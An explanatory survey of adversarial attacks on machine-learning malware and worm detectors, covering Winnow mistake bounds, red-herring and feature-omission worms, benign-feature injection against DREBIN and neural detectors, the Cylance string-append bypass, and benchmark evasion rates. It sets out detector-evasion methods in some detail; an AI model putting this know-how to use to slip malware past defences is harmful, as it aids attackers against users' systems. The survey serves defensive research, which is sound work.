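Winnow's guarantee limits how many mistakes an adversary can force the learner to make. There are n possible features, and a sample is malicious exactly when it contains a particular k of them. The learner starts with no information about which k. The adversary chooses the samples and can include any irrelevant features in them, but every label is correct.

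Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, treated this problem as a sequence of trials. In each trial the learner receives a feature vector, predicts its label and then receives the correct label. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions for every possible signature and every sequence of samples. The bound requires no assumption about how common any kind of sample is, so it suits a setting where the attacker writes the samples. But the mistakes can come at any time, so an attacker could send easy samples for months and keep the hard ones for the day of an outbreak.

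### Elimination and Winnow

The simplest learner starts with a signature that requires all n features. Whenever it misses a malicious sample, it deletes from the signature every feature the sample lacked, since the sample was malicious without them. It never deletes a required feature, so it never raises a false alarm. Each mistake deletes at least one irrelevant feature, so it makes at most n − k mistakes, where k is the number of required features. An attacker can force all n − k mistakes by leaving out one more irrelevant feature each time, as in the dropped red herring attack. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, that is 9,995 missed samples.

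Winnow gives each feature a weight, initially 1, that reflects the evidence that the signature requires it. For each sample, it adds up the weights of the features that are missing. If the sum exceeds n/2, it predicts "benign", and otherwise "malicious". The weights change only after a mistake. If Winnow misses a malicious sample, it sets the weights of the missing features to 0, because none of them can be required. If it flags a benign sample, at least one required feature must have been missing, so it doubles the weights of all the missing features. (Littlestone describes Winnow for targets that need any one of k features. This version swaps presence with absence and malicious with benign.)

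The mistake bound takes two steps to derive:

1. Every false alarm doubles the weight of at least one required feature. Winnow never sets such a weight to 0, and it can't double a weight that is already above n/2. A required feature's weight therefore doubles at most log₂ n times, so there are at most k log₂ n false alarms.
2. The weights add up to n at the start. A false alarm adds at most n/2 to the total, and a missed malicious sample removes more than n/2. The total can't fall below zero, so the number of misses is at most the number of false alarms plus 2.

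Winnow therefore makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. For k = 5 and n = 10,000, that is at most 134 mistakes.

Dropping one red herring at a time has no effect on Winnow at first, because the missing feature has a weight of only 1 and the threshold is 5,000. To get a sample past Winnow, the attacker has to leave out 5,001 features at once. Winnow then discards all 5,001. The remaining weights add up to 4,999, so no sample can exceed the threshold, and Winnow flags everything until its first false alarm, when it doubles some weights.

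The table compares these learners with two others. Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* gives a version of Winnow that halves weights where Littlestone's sets them to 0, and uses n as the threshold. The halving algorithm lists every signature consistent with the samples so far and classifies each new sample by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, but the list here starts with about 8 × 10^17 signatures, too many for the method to be practical.

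| Learner | Mistakes in the worst case | k = 5, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | n − k | 9,995 |
| Winnow, weights halved | at most 3k(1 + log₂ n) + 2 | 216 |
| Winnow, weights set to 0 | at most 2k log₂ n + 2 | 134 |
| Halving algorithm | at most log₂ of the number of signatures | 59 |
| Any deterministic learner | at least k⌊log₂(n/k)⌋ | 50 |

If the attacker doubles n to 20,000, elimination can make 10,000 more mistakes, but Winnow's bound rises by only 10.

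The difference would matter in an outbreak. For a worm with five required tokens and 400 red herrings (n = 405), Winnow makes at most 88 mistakes, of which at most 45 are missed worms. In the spread model of Newsome and colleagues, 45 misses would let the worm infect about 4% of hosts. Elimination would miss 400 samples, which would let it infect 33%.

These figures assume Winnow gets a label after every prediction, including for traffic it has just blocked. The defender would have to check each blocked flow, and the filter would keep blocking similar requests until the label came back. The figures also assume the labels are correct. Fake flows that lack the exploit's tokens but are labelled "worm" would make Littlestone's version set those tokens' weights to 0, and it could never raise them again. Blum's version can recover, but each such flow can cause up to about a constant times k extra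 mistakes.

### A limit for every learner

Venkataraman and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid these mistakes altogether. They assume that the true signature is a fixed conjunction of k critical tokens and that all labels are correct. The attacker knows which algorithm and features the defender uses, but not necessarily how the defender has tuned them. The learner can use any rule, however complex, and can update it after every sample.

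The proof relies on reflecting sets. A critical token's reflecting set contains every token that the learner has no more reason to reject than the critical token itself. Suppose the true signature is {A, B}, and the attacker plants C, which the learner cannot distinguish from A, and D, which it cannot distinguish from B. The reflecting sets are then {A, C} and {B, D}, and the learner has to choose between four equally plausible signatures. With k critical tokens and r tokens in each reflecting set, there are r^k such signatures.

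The size of the reflecting sets depends on the learner. A learner that checks only whether each token is rare in normal traffic will have larger sets than one that also checks pairs of tokens. The tokens in a set don't need identical statistics, as long as they can mislead the learner about the true signature.

The lower bound follows from an adversary argument of the kind Littlestone used. Suppose r is 8. The adversary sends a sample that contains every token from the other reflecting sets and four of the eight from this one, then declares the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. If the declared label is benign, the critical token is among the four left out; if it is malicious, the critical token is among the four included. Either way, four candidates remain. Two more samples reduce them to one, for a total of log₂ 8 = 3 mistakes. Repeating this for each of the k sets forces k log₂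 r mistakes.

A real attacker can't decide afterwards which token was critical, because the vulnerability determines that. The argument proves only that every deterministic learner has some signature on which it makes this many mistakes. The bound for randomised learners is closer to a real attack. If the critical token is equally likely to be any of the eight, any given half of them includes it with probability ½, and no learner can predict the label better than chance. The expected number of mistakes is then at least ½ k log₂ r.

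Venkataraman and colleagues also proved bounds for learners that must avoid one kind of error. The table shows these bounds for 10,000 tokens divided into five reflecting sets of 2,000.

| Learner | Mistakes that an attacker can force | k = 5, r = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | k log₂ r | about 55 |
| Randomised | ½ k log₂ r on average | about 27 |
| No false positives allowed | k(r − 1) missed worms | 9,995 |
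| No false negatives allowed | r^k − 1 false positives | 3.2 × 10^16 |

A learner that may never produce a false positive must require every token it hasn't ruled out, so the attacker can drop them one at a time. This gives exactly the bound for elimination, so no learner under that restriction can do better than elimination. Allowing a few false positives doesn't help much, since a learner limited to fewer than three can still be forced to miss 3,998 worms. A learner that may never miss a worm does far worse, because it must flag every combination of tokens that might be the signature, and each harmless sample may rule out only one.

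The limit for unrestricted learners is less discouraging. Dividing 400 red herrings among five critical tokens gives reflecting sets of 81 tokens each, for which the deterministic bound is about 32 mistakes. Even if all 32 were missed worms, the loss under the spread model would be about 3% of hosts. The damage becomes serious when the learner must produce almost no false positives, which is what operators of a blocking filter usually want.

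A learner could do better if one of the assumptions failed. The attacker might not find convincing substitutes for the critical tokens, and with r = 1 the bound is zero.

The proof also counts errors on harmless samples that only an attacker would send, which a defender may not care about. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore considered a learner that only has to be right about worms and normal traffic. They describe any gap between the two with d, the share of the critical tokens that occur together in normal traffic. For learners that use a weighted sum, such as Winnow, the lower bound becomes log r / log(1/d). With r = 2,000 and five critical tokens, this is about 34 mistakes if four of the tokens occur together in normal traffic, but only about 5 if no two do. A smaller lower bound doesn't prove that any learner achieves it, and Venkataraman and colleagues say only that pattern extraction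 "may work" for exploits with such a gap.

If the signature changes, the learner may never converge. Blum describes a variant of Winnow that never lets a weight fall below ½, so that a discarded feature can regain its weight. It makes a number of mistakes proportional to log n for each feature the adversary adds to the target. A worm could therefore keep causing mistakes for as long as it had new vulnerabilities to switch to.

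### Worms whose identifying content the features miss

All these bounds assume that the learner's features include the ones that identify the worm. Two studies from 2007 tested Polygraph and Hamsa on worms for which this was not true.

In *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues used an old flaw in a library that reads PNG images. The exploit omits a colour table that the format requires for certain images. If one feature records the colour table and a second records the transparency data that normally follows it, a harmless image has the vector (1,1) and the exploit has (0,1). A conjunction signature can require features but can't forbid them, so any signature that matches the exploit also matches the harmless image. The learners also would not have had the colour table as a feature, because they take their tokens from the suspicious pool, where it never occurs.

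The experiment used more than 147,000 images as innocuous traffic and trained both systems on pools of 5 to 200 exploit samples with no noise. The median conjunction, token-subsequence and Hamsa signatures missed every worm in the test pool. The best signature of these three types missed 82.7% of the worms, and the best Bayes signature missed 63%. Trying 300 combinations of settings for Hamsa did not improve its results.

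The signatures failed partly because of irrelevant features that nobody had planted. Web servers put the date and time in each response. The innocuous pool was older than the worm samples, so the samples' timestamps never occurred in it, and the learners treated them as signs of a worm. This limited the signatures to a window of ten minutes for one version of the exploit and one minute for the other. In a few cases, Hamsa's final refinement step added the timestamp to a fairly general signature.

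In theory, allowing signatures to forbid features would raise the mistake bound only slightly. Adding an "absent" counterpart for each of 10,000 features doubles n, which raises Winnow's bound by 10 mistakes. In practice, the learner would first need the right feature on its list, and the worm could evade detection by including a forbidden feature that didn't harm the exploit. A byte-level detector also can't tell whether the table is missing, because the same bytes might occur elsewhere in the file.

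In *Catch Me, If You Can*, Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna tested a worm that was written in a scripting language and attacked a web application. The worm didn't have to overwrite a memory address, so it lacked the fixed bytes that the best Polygraph signatures depended on. They trained on up to 200 worm samples, again without noise, and tested on 15,049 others.

Without clustering, Polygraph's conjunction signature caught every worm but also matched 52% of innocuous requests, because the samples had little in common beyond the address of the application's main page. With clustering, conjunction signatures missed 15.9% of worms and token-subsequence signatures missed 18.2%. An early version of the paper gave these figures as 82.7% and 91.6% because of a fault in Polygraph's reporting. One typical Hamsa signature, learned from 200 samples, missed 91.8% of worms. It consisted mostly of two-byte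 tokens that happened to occur in the encrypted part of the worm.

The corrected Polygraph figures are much less alarming than the Hamsa result. A filter that stops five worms in six would slow an outbreak considerably but wouldn't end it. The experimenters also made Polygraph's task easier by cutting each flow to about 1 KB, which they did to keep its running time manageable.

### Running the vulnerable program

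Semantic analysis runs the program that the worm attacks instead of guessing from byte frequencies. The lower bounds still apply if the defender uses the program only to label samples. They don't apply in the same way if the defender also alters a captured worm and checks whether it still works, because the learner then chooses some of its own samples.

For a worm with five required tokens and 400 red herrings, the defender could test each token by removing it and running the program, which would take 405 runs. A binary search would find each required token in about nine runs, or roughly 45 in total, provided that the altered messages remained valid. The defender would make the wrong guesses on a test machine, and the attacker couldn't prolong the process by releasing new variants.

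ShieldGen (Cui et al., 2007) takes this approach. It splits a message into its protocol fields and starts with a signature that contains every constraint the exploit satisfies. It then relaxes the constraints, sends the altered messages to a monitored host and drops any constraint the exploit works without. Because it takes into account what each field is for, its signature is less likely to depend on a timestamp.

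Van Gundy and colleagues thought ShieldGen could probably handle the image flaw, because its rule for buffer overflows would detect that the exploit needs a block of more than 256 bytes. They were less confident about omitted features in general. ShieldGen doesn't try every combination of fields, so if removing the transparency data stopped the exploit, it might treat that data as the only cause and never test what happens when the colour table is put back. And if the protocol allowed a feature to be left out, the initial signature would contain no constraint about the omission for ShieldGen to test.

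The method also loses the main advantage of network signatures, which is that they need no access to the programs they protect. The defender needs a parser for each protocol, a working copy of each vulnerable program on the right platform, and a reliable way to recognise a successful attack. A monitor that looks for overwritten memory addresses would presumably miss the scripting worm, which doesn't overwrite any.

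## How added features outweigh malicious evidence in a trained detector

After training, a detector's weights stay the same until its next update. During that time, an attacker who wants a benign verdict only needs to change the result of a calculation, without having to influence training. In a linear detector such as DREBIN, that calculation is a single sum.

Suppose an app has the five features that contributed most to detecting the FakeInstaller family, whose weights add up to 3.55. Suppose also that the threshold is 1 and that the attacker knows of four harmless features with negative weights. (The threshold and the negative weights are only illustrative.)

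| Feature added | Weight | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.55 |
| map library | −0.9 | 2.65 |
| calendar view | −0.8 | 1.85 |
| printing service | −0.6 | 1.25 |
| photo viewer | −0.4 | 0.85 |

The app still has all five malicious features, and each still contributes its full weight. But the detector compares only the total score with the threshold. With 3.55 points for malware and 2.7 against it, the total is 0.85, the same as for an app with a single mildly suspicious feature worth 0.85.

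In this example, the attacker has to close a 2.55-point gap between the score and the threshold. The vector doesn't count repeats, so the attacker has to add different features whose weights total −2.55 or lower. Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that limits the size of every weight. If no weight could go below −0.25, the attacker would need at least eleven features instead of four. The limit applies to malicious features too, so the detector also needs more of them to reach the threshold.

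### The same sum inside a neural network

The first layer of a neural network has a matrix of weights, W₁, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each feature. Multiplying this matrix by a vector x of zeros and ones picks out the columns for the features that are present and adds them up:

W₁x = Σ w_s over the features present,

where w_s is the column for feature s. In a linear detector, each column is a single number. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, has 200 units in its first hidden layer, so each column contains 200 numbers. The network adds the columns first and only then applies its non-linear step, which sets negative sums to zero. The later layers receive the totals, with no record of which features produced them.

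Herzog and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting trained DeepDrebin networks as models that process each feature separately and then add up the results. The rewritten models reproduced the original networks' results exactly, without retraining.

The median app in their collection has 199 strings, and the usual vocabulary covers about a quarter of them, so the first layer adds up only about fifty columns. An attacker who adds a hundred features from the vocabulary would supply about two thirds of the terms in the sum.

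The toy network from earlier shows how this can go wrong. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, T + S − 1) and h₂ = max(0, M − T), where T is sending texts, S is reading the subscriber's number and M is the map library. The score is 2h₁ − h₂ and the threshold is 1. Suppose the network also has a calendar view feature, with weights (−0.8, 0) into h₁ and h₂, and five other harmless features, each with weights (0, 0.5).

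| App | Sums, before negatives become zero | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and S only | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| with the map library | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| with the calendar view | (0.2, −1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 |
| with the five other features | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 |

The map library, which was enough to defeat the toy linear detector, has no effect on this network. The calendar view's negative number offsets the evidence from T and S, so the hidden unit that signals malware falls from 1 to 0.2. The five other features leave the malware signal at 1 but together raise the benign signal until it outweighs the malware signal. The first two of the five don't change the score, so an attacker who tested features one at a time might wrongly discard them.

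Herzog and colleagues found both effects in trained networks. They classed each hidden unit as malware or benign by whether it raised or lowered the malware score on average over the training apps. In DeepDrebin, the attack cancelled malware signals, and the share of the time that malware units were active fell from 28% to 13%. They also built a network that keeps only the largest contribution to each unit (max pooling), so that added features cannot lower a unit's value. In that network, the attack did not change the malware units, but it raised the activity of benign units from 63% to 71%, and a white-box attacker still evaded the detector about 96% of the time. Preventing cancellation is therefore not enough if the final layer can still subtract benign signals from the score.

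Decision trees use branches rather than summed weights, so an added feature can send a sample down a different branch, as in the toy tree that returns "benign" when the map library is present. In the same study, white-box additions defeated every non-monotone tree-based detector.

### When a changed vector is a working program

Feature extraction converts programs into vectors and can't be run in reverse. Many programs share the same vector, and some vectors don't correspond to any working program. An attacker who finds a vector that evades the detector still has to find a program that produces it.

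Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that any such attack has to define and satisfy:

- Available transformations: the changes the attacker is able to make, such as adding code but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the attacker has to rely on a set of tests.
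- Plausibility: the program must look ordinary to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that the defender does before extracting features, such as deleting code that can never run.

Simple attacks often add features that a defender can filter out. If an attacker adds permissions to an Android app's manifest, for example, the defender can ignore any that the code never uses.

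Satisfying the constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ is the intended change and η is the side effects, the altered program has the vector x + δ + η. For example, an attacker might want to add a library call with a weight of −0.9. To make the call look genuine, they also have to add the code that prepares its inputs, which may bring in a permission with a weight of +0.3 and a component name with a weight of +0.1. The addition then lowers the score by only 0.5. If the side effects' weights added up to more than 0.9, the addition would make the app look more malicious.

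Adding the same code to two apps can have different side effects, because the merging tool may have to rename components or resolve conflicts. The attacker therefore usually can't calculate the exact result in advance, and has to build the altered app and check.

Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that if no permitted change to a program's feature vector evades a detector, no real program made with those changes will evade it either, because every altered program has a vector. Conversely, if some permitted change to the vector does evade the detector, a real attack exists as long as the attacker can produce any permitted change in a real program. Side effects usually prevent this, so a successful attack on vectors shows only that a real attack may be possible.

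### Transplanting code into Android malware

To find out how much the constraints hinder an attacker in practice, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM using real apps. They collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, and labelled them with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Apps with no detections counted as benign, and those with at least four counted as malicious. They trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the rest. Because the split was random, the detectors were trained on malware from the same period as the test apps, which makes evasion harder.

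In this experiment, a white-box attacker copies pieces of working code from benign apps into the malware, along with whatever the code depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues first put each piece into a nearly empty app to record the features it adds, including side effects. For each malicious app, they then ranked the pieces by how much they would lower its score, counting only features the app didn't already have. They ruled out pieces that would add a dangerous permission or more than one new permission of any kind. The attack added the remaining pieces in order until the score reached its target. The transplanted code never runs, so it doesn't interfere with the malicious function, and they designed it to be hard for static analysis to recognise as dead code.

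They used two targets: a score just past the threshold, and a score typical of benign apps.

| Detector and target | Malware detected before the attack | Transplants without tool errors | Evasion among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, just past the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, typical benign score | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, just past the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
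| Sec-SVM, typical benign score | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The reported success rate of 100% leaves out apps that the transplantation tool failed to process. If those count as failures, the rate is between 73.3% and 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, and a determined attacker could presumably fix many of them. However, the errors were more common when the attack had to add more code, so Sec-SVM made evasion somewhat harder in practice.

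That benefit was small compared with its cost. The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps, of which DREBIN detected about 90% before the attack and Sec-SVM only 69%. (Pierazzi and colleagues think part of this loss came from their own implementation, which was harder to train well.)

Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 feature changes on average, but a single piece of transplanted code can add many features at once. The attack usually took less than 100 seconds per app, and the size and complexity of most altered apps stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overestimates how well a defence like Sec-SVM works.

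Their checks on the finished apps were fairly basic. They installed and started each app on an emulator, which shows that the app isn't badly broken but doesn't test all its functions. They had no human analysts judge whether the apps looked plausible, relying instead on the fact that nearly all the added code came from real apps.

Running an app would show that the transplanted code never executes, but attackers can also evade detectors that watch behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Rosenberg and colleagues that does this by adding system calls that run but do nothing useful.

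### Whether simulated attacks can stand in for real ones

Building and testing altered programs is slow, so most research on robust detectors simulates an attacker who edits the feature vector directly. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training against this simulated attacker also protects a detector from real attacks.

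The experiments used four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure. Their features, 6,087 for SL2013 and 961 for Hidost, are paths through the references that connect the objects in the file. The other two are versions of PDFRate, a detector with 135 features that describe a file's metadata and content, such as how often certain keywords occur. One version uses the numerical values, and the other uses only whether each value is zero.

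The simulated attacker looks for a vector x that minimises

f(x) + λc(x),

where f(x) is the detector's score, c(x) measures how far x is from the original malicious vector, and λ sets the price of each change. For features that are either 0 or 1, c(x) is simply the number of features changed. Tong and colleagues ran this attack on the malicious training samples, added the resulting vectors to the training data as malware, retrained the detector and repeated the process.

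Tong and colleagues then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files. It uses the detector's score to guide its search and runs the altered files in an isolated environment to check that they are still malicious. For comparison, they also retrained the detectors on EvadeML's output. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

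| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

The simulation was a good substitute for real attacks on PDFRate but not on the structural detectors, which EvadeML still evaded with 38 and 30 files. One problem is that the simulated attacker can remove features that the malware needs, such as the path to the script that carries out the attack. The detector would then learn from a sample that could not work as malware.

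Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. They found only eight in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the zero-or-not version of PDFRate. The last column shows the results of preventing the simulated attacker from changing these features, which are close to or better than those from retraining on EvadeML. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript, which an expert might have chosen, worked for SL2013 but stopped just 53 of the 100 attacks on Hidost.

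Conserved features alone are not enough to detect malware. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but when Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Benign files can have these features too. A standard statistical method for choosing eight features picked only three of the conserved ones, because it selects features that separate malware from benign files, whether or not the malware needs them.

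EvadeML also deletes and swaps objects, so these results don't measure feature injection alone. Two other attacks in the study are closer to pure injection. Mimicry+ adds content to a malicious PDF so that its features resemble those of a benign file, and Tong and colleagues checked that the resulting files were still malicious. It largely evaded the numerical version of PDFRate retrained on EvadeML, but not the version retrained on simulated attacks. MalGAN, which only adds features, completely evaded most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML and none of those retrained with conserved features fixed. The MalGAN result is weaker evidence about real files, because Tong and colleagues applied it only to feature vectors.

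Simulated attacks therefore seem a reasonable substitute for real ones if they preserve what the malware needs to work. Training on them may even prepare a detector better for new attacks than training on one real attack does. But the evidence comes from one file format, one kind of classifier and 100 test files. Training on simulated attacks also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files, especially at very low false-positive rates, though holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of the loss.

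### The Cylance bypass

Commercial detectors have had the same weakness. Herzog and colleagues cite an attack by Liang and colleagues on the phishing classifier then used in Google's Chrome browser. The attack worked by inserting features associated with benign pages. A better-known case involved CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance that used a neural network to classify programs.

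On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber, published a way to evade Cylance's AI antimalware product. They found that its model relied heavily on strings and was strongly biased in favour of a particular computer game. They could change a malicious file's score enough to avoid detection by appending selected strings to it. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their results, in which the method worked on all of the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Ashkenazy said the project, including the write-up, took about a week.

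Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that there was a problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the technique had a success rate of 50% in Cylance's own tests, compared with about 85% in the original research. CERT, which publishes warnings about security flaws, did not explain the difference, but considered the attack to require little effort in either case.

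BlackBerry described three changes to the product. It added controls to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score, adjusted the model to recognise when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Removing a feature sets its weight in the sum to zero, and the other two changes limit how much a group of added features can contribute. These changes do not necessarily prevent other benign features from lowering the score.

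CERT also thought that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering, although it expected the update to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that blocking particular strings would be quick but easy to defeat, and that a proper fix would involve choosing different features and retraining the model.

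BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported in September that the testing company SE Labs had tried to evade the updated product with the same techniques and some additional ones, and that the product detected every altered sample. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't give the number of samples, so it is hard to tell how thorough the test was. CERT's prediction was also uncertain, because it relied on an analogy with image-recognition neural networks. At the time, CERT knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder. The Android experiment by Pierazzi and colleagues, from the same year, suggests that file structure is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who knows the model.

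## What an attacker can do without knowing the features

The researchers who evaded Cylance's product had found that its model relied heavily on strings. An attacker who can't discover which features a detector uses has to add content without knowing whether it will affect the score. How much this hinders them depends on what else they don't know.

### Features, model and verdict

An attacker may not know the feature set, the model that turns features into a score, or the verdict on a given sample, and any one of these can be secret when the others are not. Designers of research detectors often publish the features. A filter on a company's mail server may give the sender no sign that it blocked a message. Consumer antivirus vendors usually keep their features secret, but anyone can install the product and collect verdicts in private.

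An attacker who knows none of the three is strictly blind, and can only add some content and send the sample once. An attacker who sees verdicts can add a little at a time, submit each version and stop as soon as one passes. Suppose the toy malware from earlier scores 1.8 against a threshold of 1, and the attacker has four random pieces of code to add, with weights of −0.9, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. Adding them in that order moves the score to 0.9, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.5. An attacker who sees verdicts stops after the first piece because the sample passes, while a strictly blind attacker who adds all four submits a sample that the detector still flags.

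A random walk gives a rough idea of how much stopping early helps. Suppose a sample starts ten steps above the threshold and the attacker adds 100 pieces, each of which moves the score one step up or down with equal probability. The final score is at or below the threshold 18% of the time, but the score reaches the threshold at some point 32% of the time, because nearly every walk that ends below the threshold has an equally likely mirror image that reaches it and then rises back above it. Stopping early matters more if random additions tend to raise the score, as random dictionary words did in the spam experiment, and less if they tend to lower it.

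### PDFRate: known features and a single submission

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov tested attackers who knew the features but received no feedback. Their target was PDFRate, then an online service that scored PDF files using the votes of 1,000 decision trees. They classed attackers by whether each had good knowledge of the features, the training data and the classification algorithm, which gives eight combinations. They tested only the four in which the attacker knew the features, because they were not aware of any technique for attacking without that knowledge.

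Even these attackers had incomplete knowledge. PDFRate used 202 features, and its designers had described 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could alter only 68. They could raise or lower 35 of these and only raise the other 33. They started from 100 malicious files that were already in PDFRate's training data, which made evasion harder. Before the attack, PDFRate gave 97 of them a score of 100%.

They tried two attacks, both of which insert content that a PDF reader ignores. In the mimicry attack, they made 30 versions of a malicious file, each with its features changed to resemble those of a different benign file, and submitted the version that did best against a substitute detector. In the other attack, they trained a support vector machine on files of their own, then changed the malicious file's features to lower the score it gave the file, while staying close to the features of real benign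 files.

An attacker who knew only the features brought the median PDFRate score down to about 42% with mimicry and 34% with a substitute detector's score. An attacker who also had the training data and the algorithm brought it down to 28% with mimicry, so the extra knowledge helped less than one might expect. The substitute didn't have to be very accurate, since the one that produced the 34% result classified only 61% of PDFRate's training files correctly.

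PDFRate had no official threshold, so a lower score did not necessarily mean that a file had evaded detection. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as benign in every attack except the mimicry attack in which the attacker knew only the features.

PDFRate's designers had expected attacks and proposed defending against them by altering some of the malicious training samples in the way an attacker would. They assumed that the attacker would give the most important features values typical of benign files. Šrndić and Laskov found that the defence worked against this attack, but that the attack was ineffective on real files because changing one feature disturbed others. Their mimicry attack reduced the defended detector's accuracy to below 10%. Accuracy recovered when they trained the detector on mimicry samples instead. The defence therefore depended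 on guessing the attack correctly, which they considered unrealistic.

### Adding the features of a random benign app

An attacker can avoid having to choose features by adding a lot of benign content at once. Malware authors already do something similar when they hide malicious code in a useful app. Dillon (2020), in *Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning*, simulated this by adding the features of randomly chosen benign apps to malware. The simulated attacker doesn't need to know the features or the model, and submits each sample only once, so this is close to a strictly blind attack.

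The data came from 61,180 benign and 28,498 malicious Android apps. Dillon used three types of feature: 3,438 intents, 19,827 permissions and the 20,000 most common API strings. The API strings gave the software packages and classes of an app's function calls, but not the function names. The detector was a neural network with 20 layers of 1,024 units. Dillon trained it on a random 70% of the apps and tested it on the rest, using each type of feature separately and then all three together.

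Of the three feature types, the network did best with API strings on unaltered apps, missing only 3% of malware. When Dillon added benign features to the malware, the network missed 55%. Miss rates also rose steeply for the other feature types, though Dillon shows them only in a chart. The API detector may have degraded most because a benign app contributes many more API strings than permissions, but Dillon doesn't test this explanation. Benign features from test-set apps, which the network had not learned from, worked only slightly better for the attacker than those from training-set apps.

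Overall accuracy fell by only about 15 points, because two thirds of the test apps were benign and the attack didn't touch them. (For the same reason, the false-positive rate shouldn't have changed, but Dillon reports a rise of one or two points without explaining it.)

Dillon then trained the network on similar mixtures, adding features from a new random selection of benign apps to the malicious samples on each pass through the training data. With all three feature types, the retrained network did almost as well on altered malware as the original network had on unaltered malware. With API strings alone, it rejected the vast majority of the attacks, but with permissions or intents alone it did much worse. Dillon interpreted the results to mean that the network had learned to ignore the amount of benign content and respond only to malicious features.

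These results probably overstate how well the defence works. Dillon tested the retrained network only on the kind of random mixture it had trained on, and the PDFRate experiments show that such a test can be a poor guide to how a detector handles a different attack. The test set was also the validation set during training, but this probably had little effect because Dillon didn't use it to decide when to stop training and did little tuning. The random split matters more, since the network could have trained on apps newer than those in the test. Dillon also combined only feature vectors and didn't build any working apps.

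### Five attackers with the same code fragments

The benchmark by Herzog and colleagues includes an attacker who doesn't know the features, the case that Šrndić and Laskov had left open. It gives five attackers the same collection of 33,280 code fragments, which earlier researchers had taken from benign Android apps. Each attacker can add up to 100 fragments to an app. The five differ in what they know and how they choose:

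- The blind attacker draws fragments at random from the whole collection.
- The informed random attacker also draws at random, but only from fragments that add at least one feature the detector reads and the app lacks.
- EvadeDroid draws a fragment at random and keeps it only if the detector's score falls.
- AdvDroidZero uses the detector's responses to guide a search through groups of similar changes.
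- The white-box attacker calculates which fragment lowers the score most and adds that one.

All five attackers, including the blind one, see the verdict after each addition and stop when it changes to "benign". The blind attacker doesn't see the features, model or score.

Herzog and colleagues ran the attacks every month from July 2022 to December 2024 on the malware that each detector had caught that month. The detectors received labels for 400 new apps a month, but none of the altered malware entered their training data. The table gives attack success rates for three of the detectors and the average over all 13 that are not monotone. (No attacker ever evaded the monotone ones, which include the new detector MalSets.)

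| Attacker | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | RAMDA | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 66.8% | 49.5% | 12.2% | 62.3% |
| Informed random | 97.0% | 76.8% | 15.3% | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | 78.4% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | 100% | 99.4% | 36.5% | 89.5% |
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 64.4% | 96.4% |

Knowing the features raised the average success rate of random additions by about 20 points. The informed attacker's only advantage was avoiding wasted additions. Repeated fragments explain little of the blind attacker's waste, since 100 draws from 33,280 fragments should produce only about 0.15 repeats on average. The waste must come mainly from fragments that add nothing the detector reads, or only features that the app already has. For a detector with the usual vocabulary of 10,000 strings, only 3,143 fragments remain after removing those that have no effect or the same effect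 as another fragment. A blind attacker could presumably make up some of the difference by adding more code.

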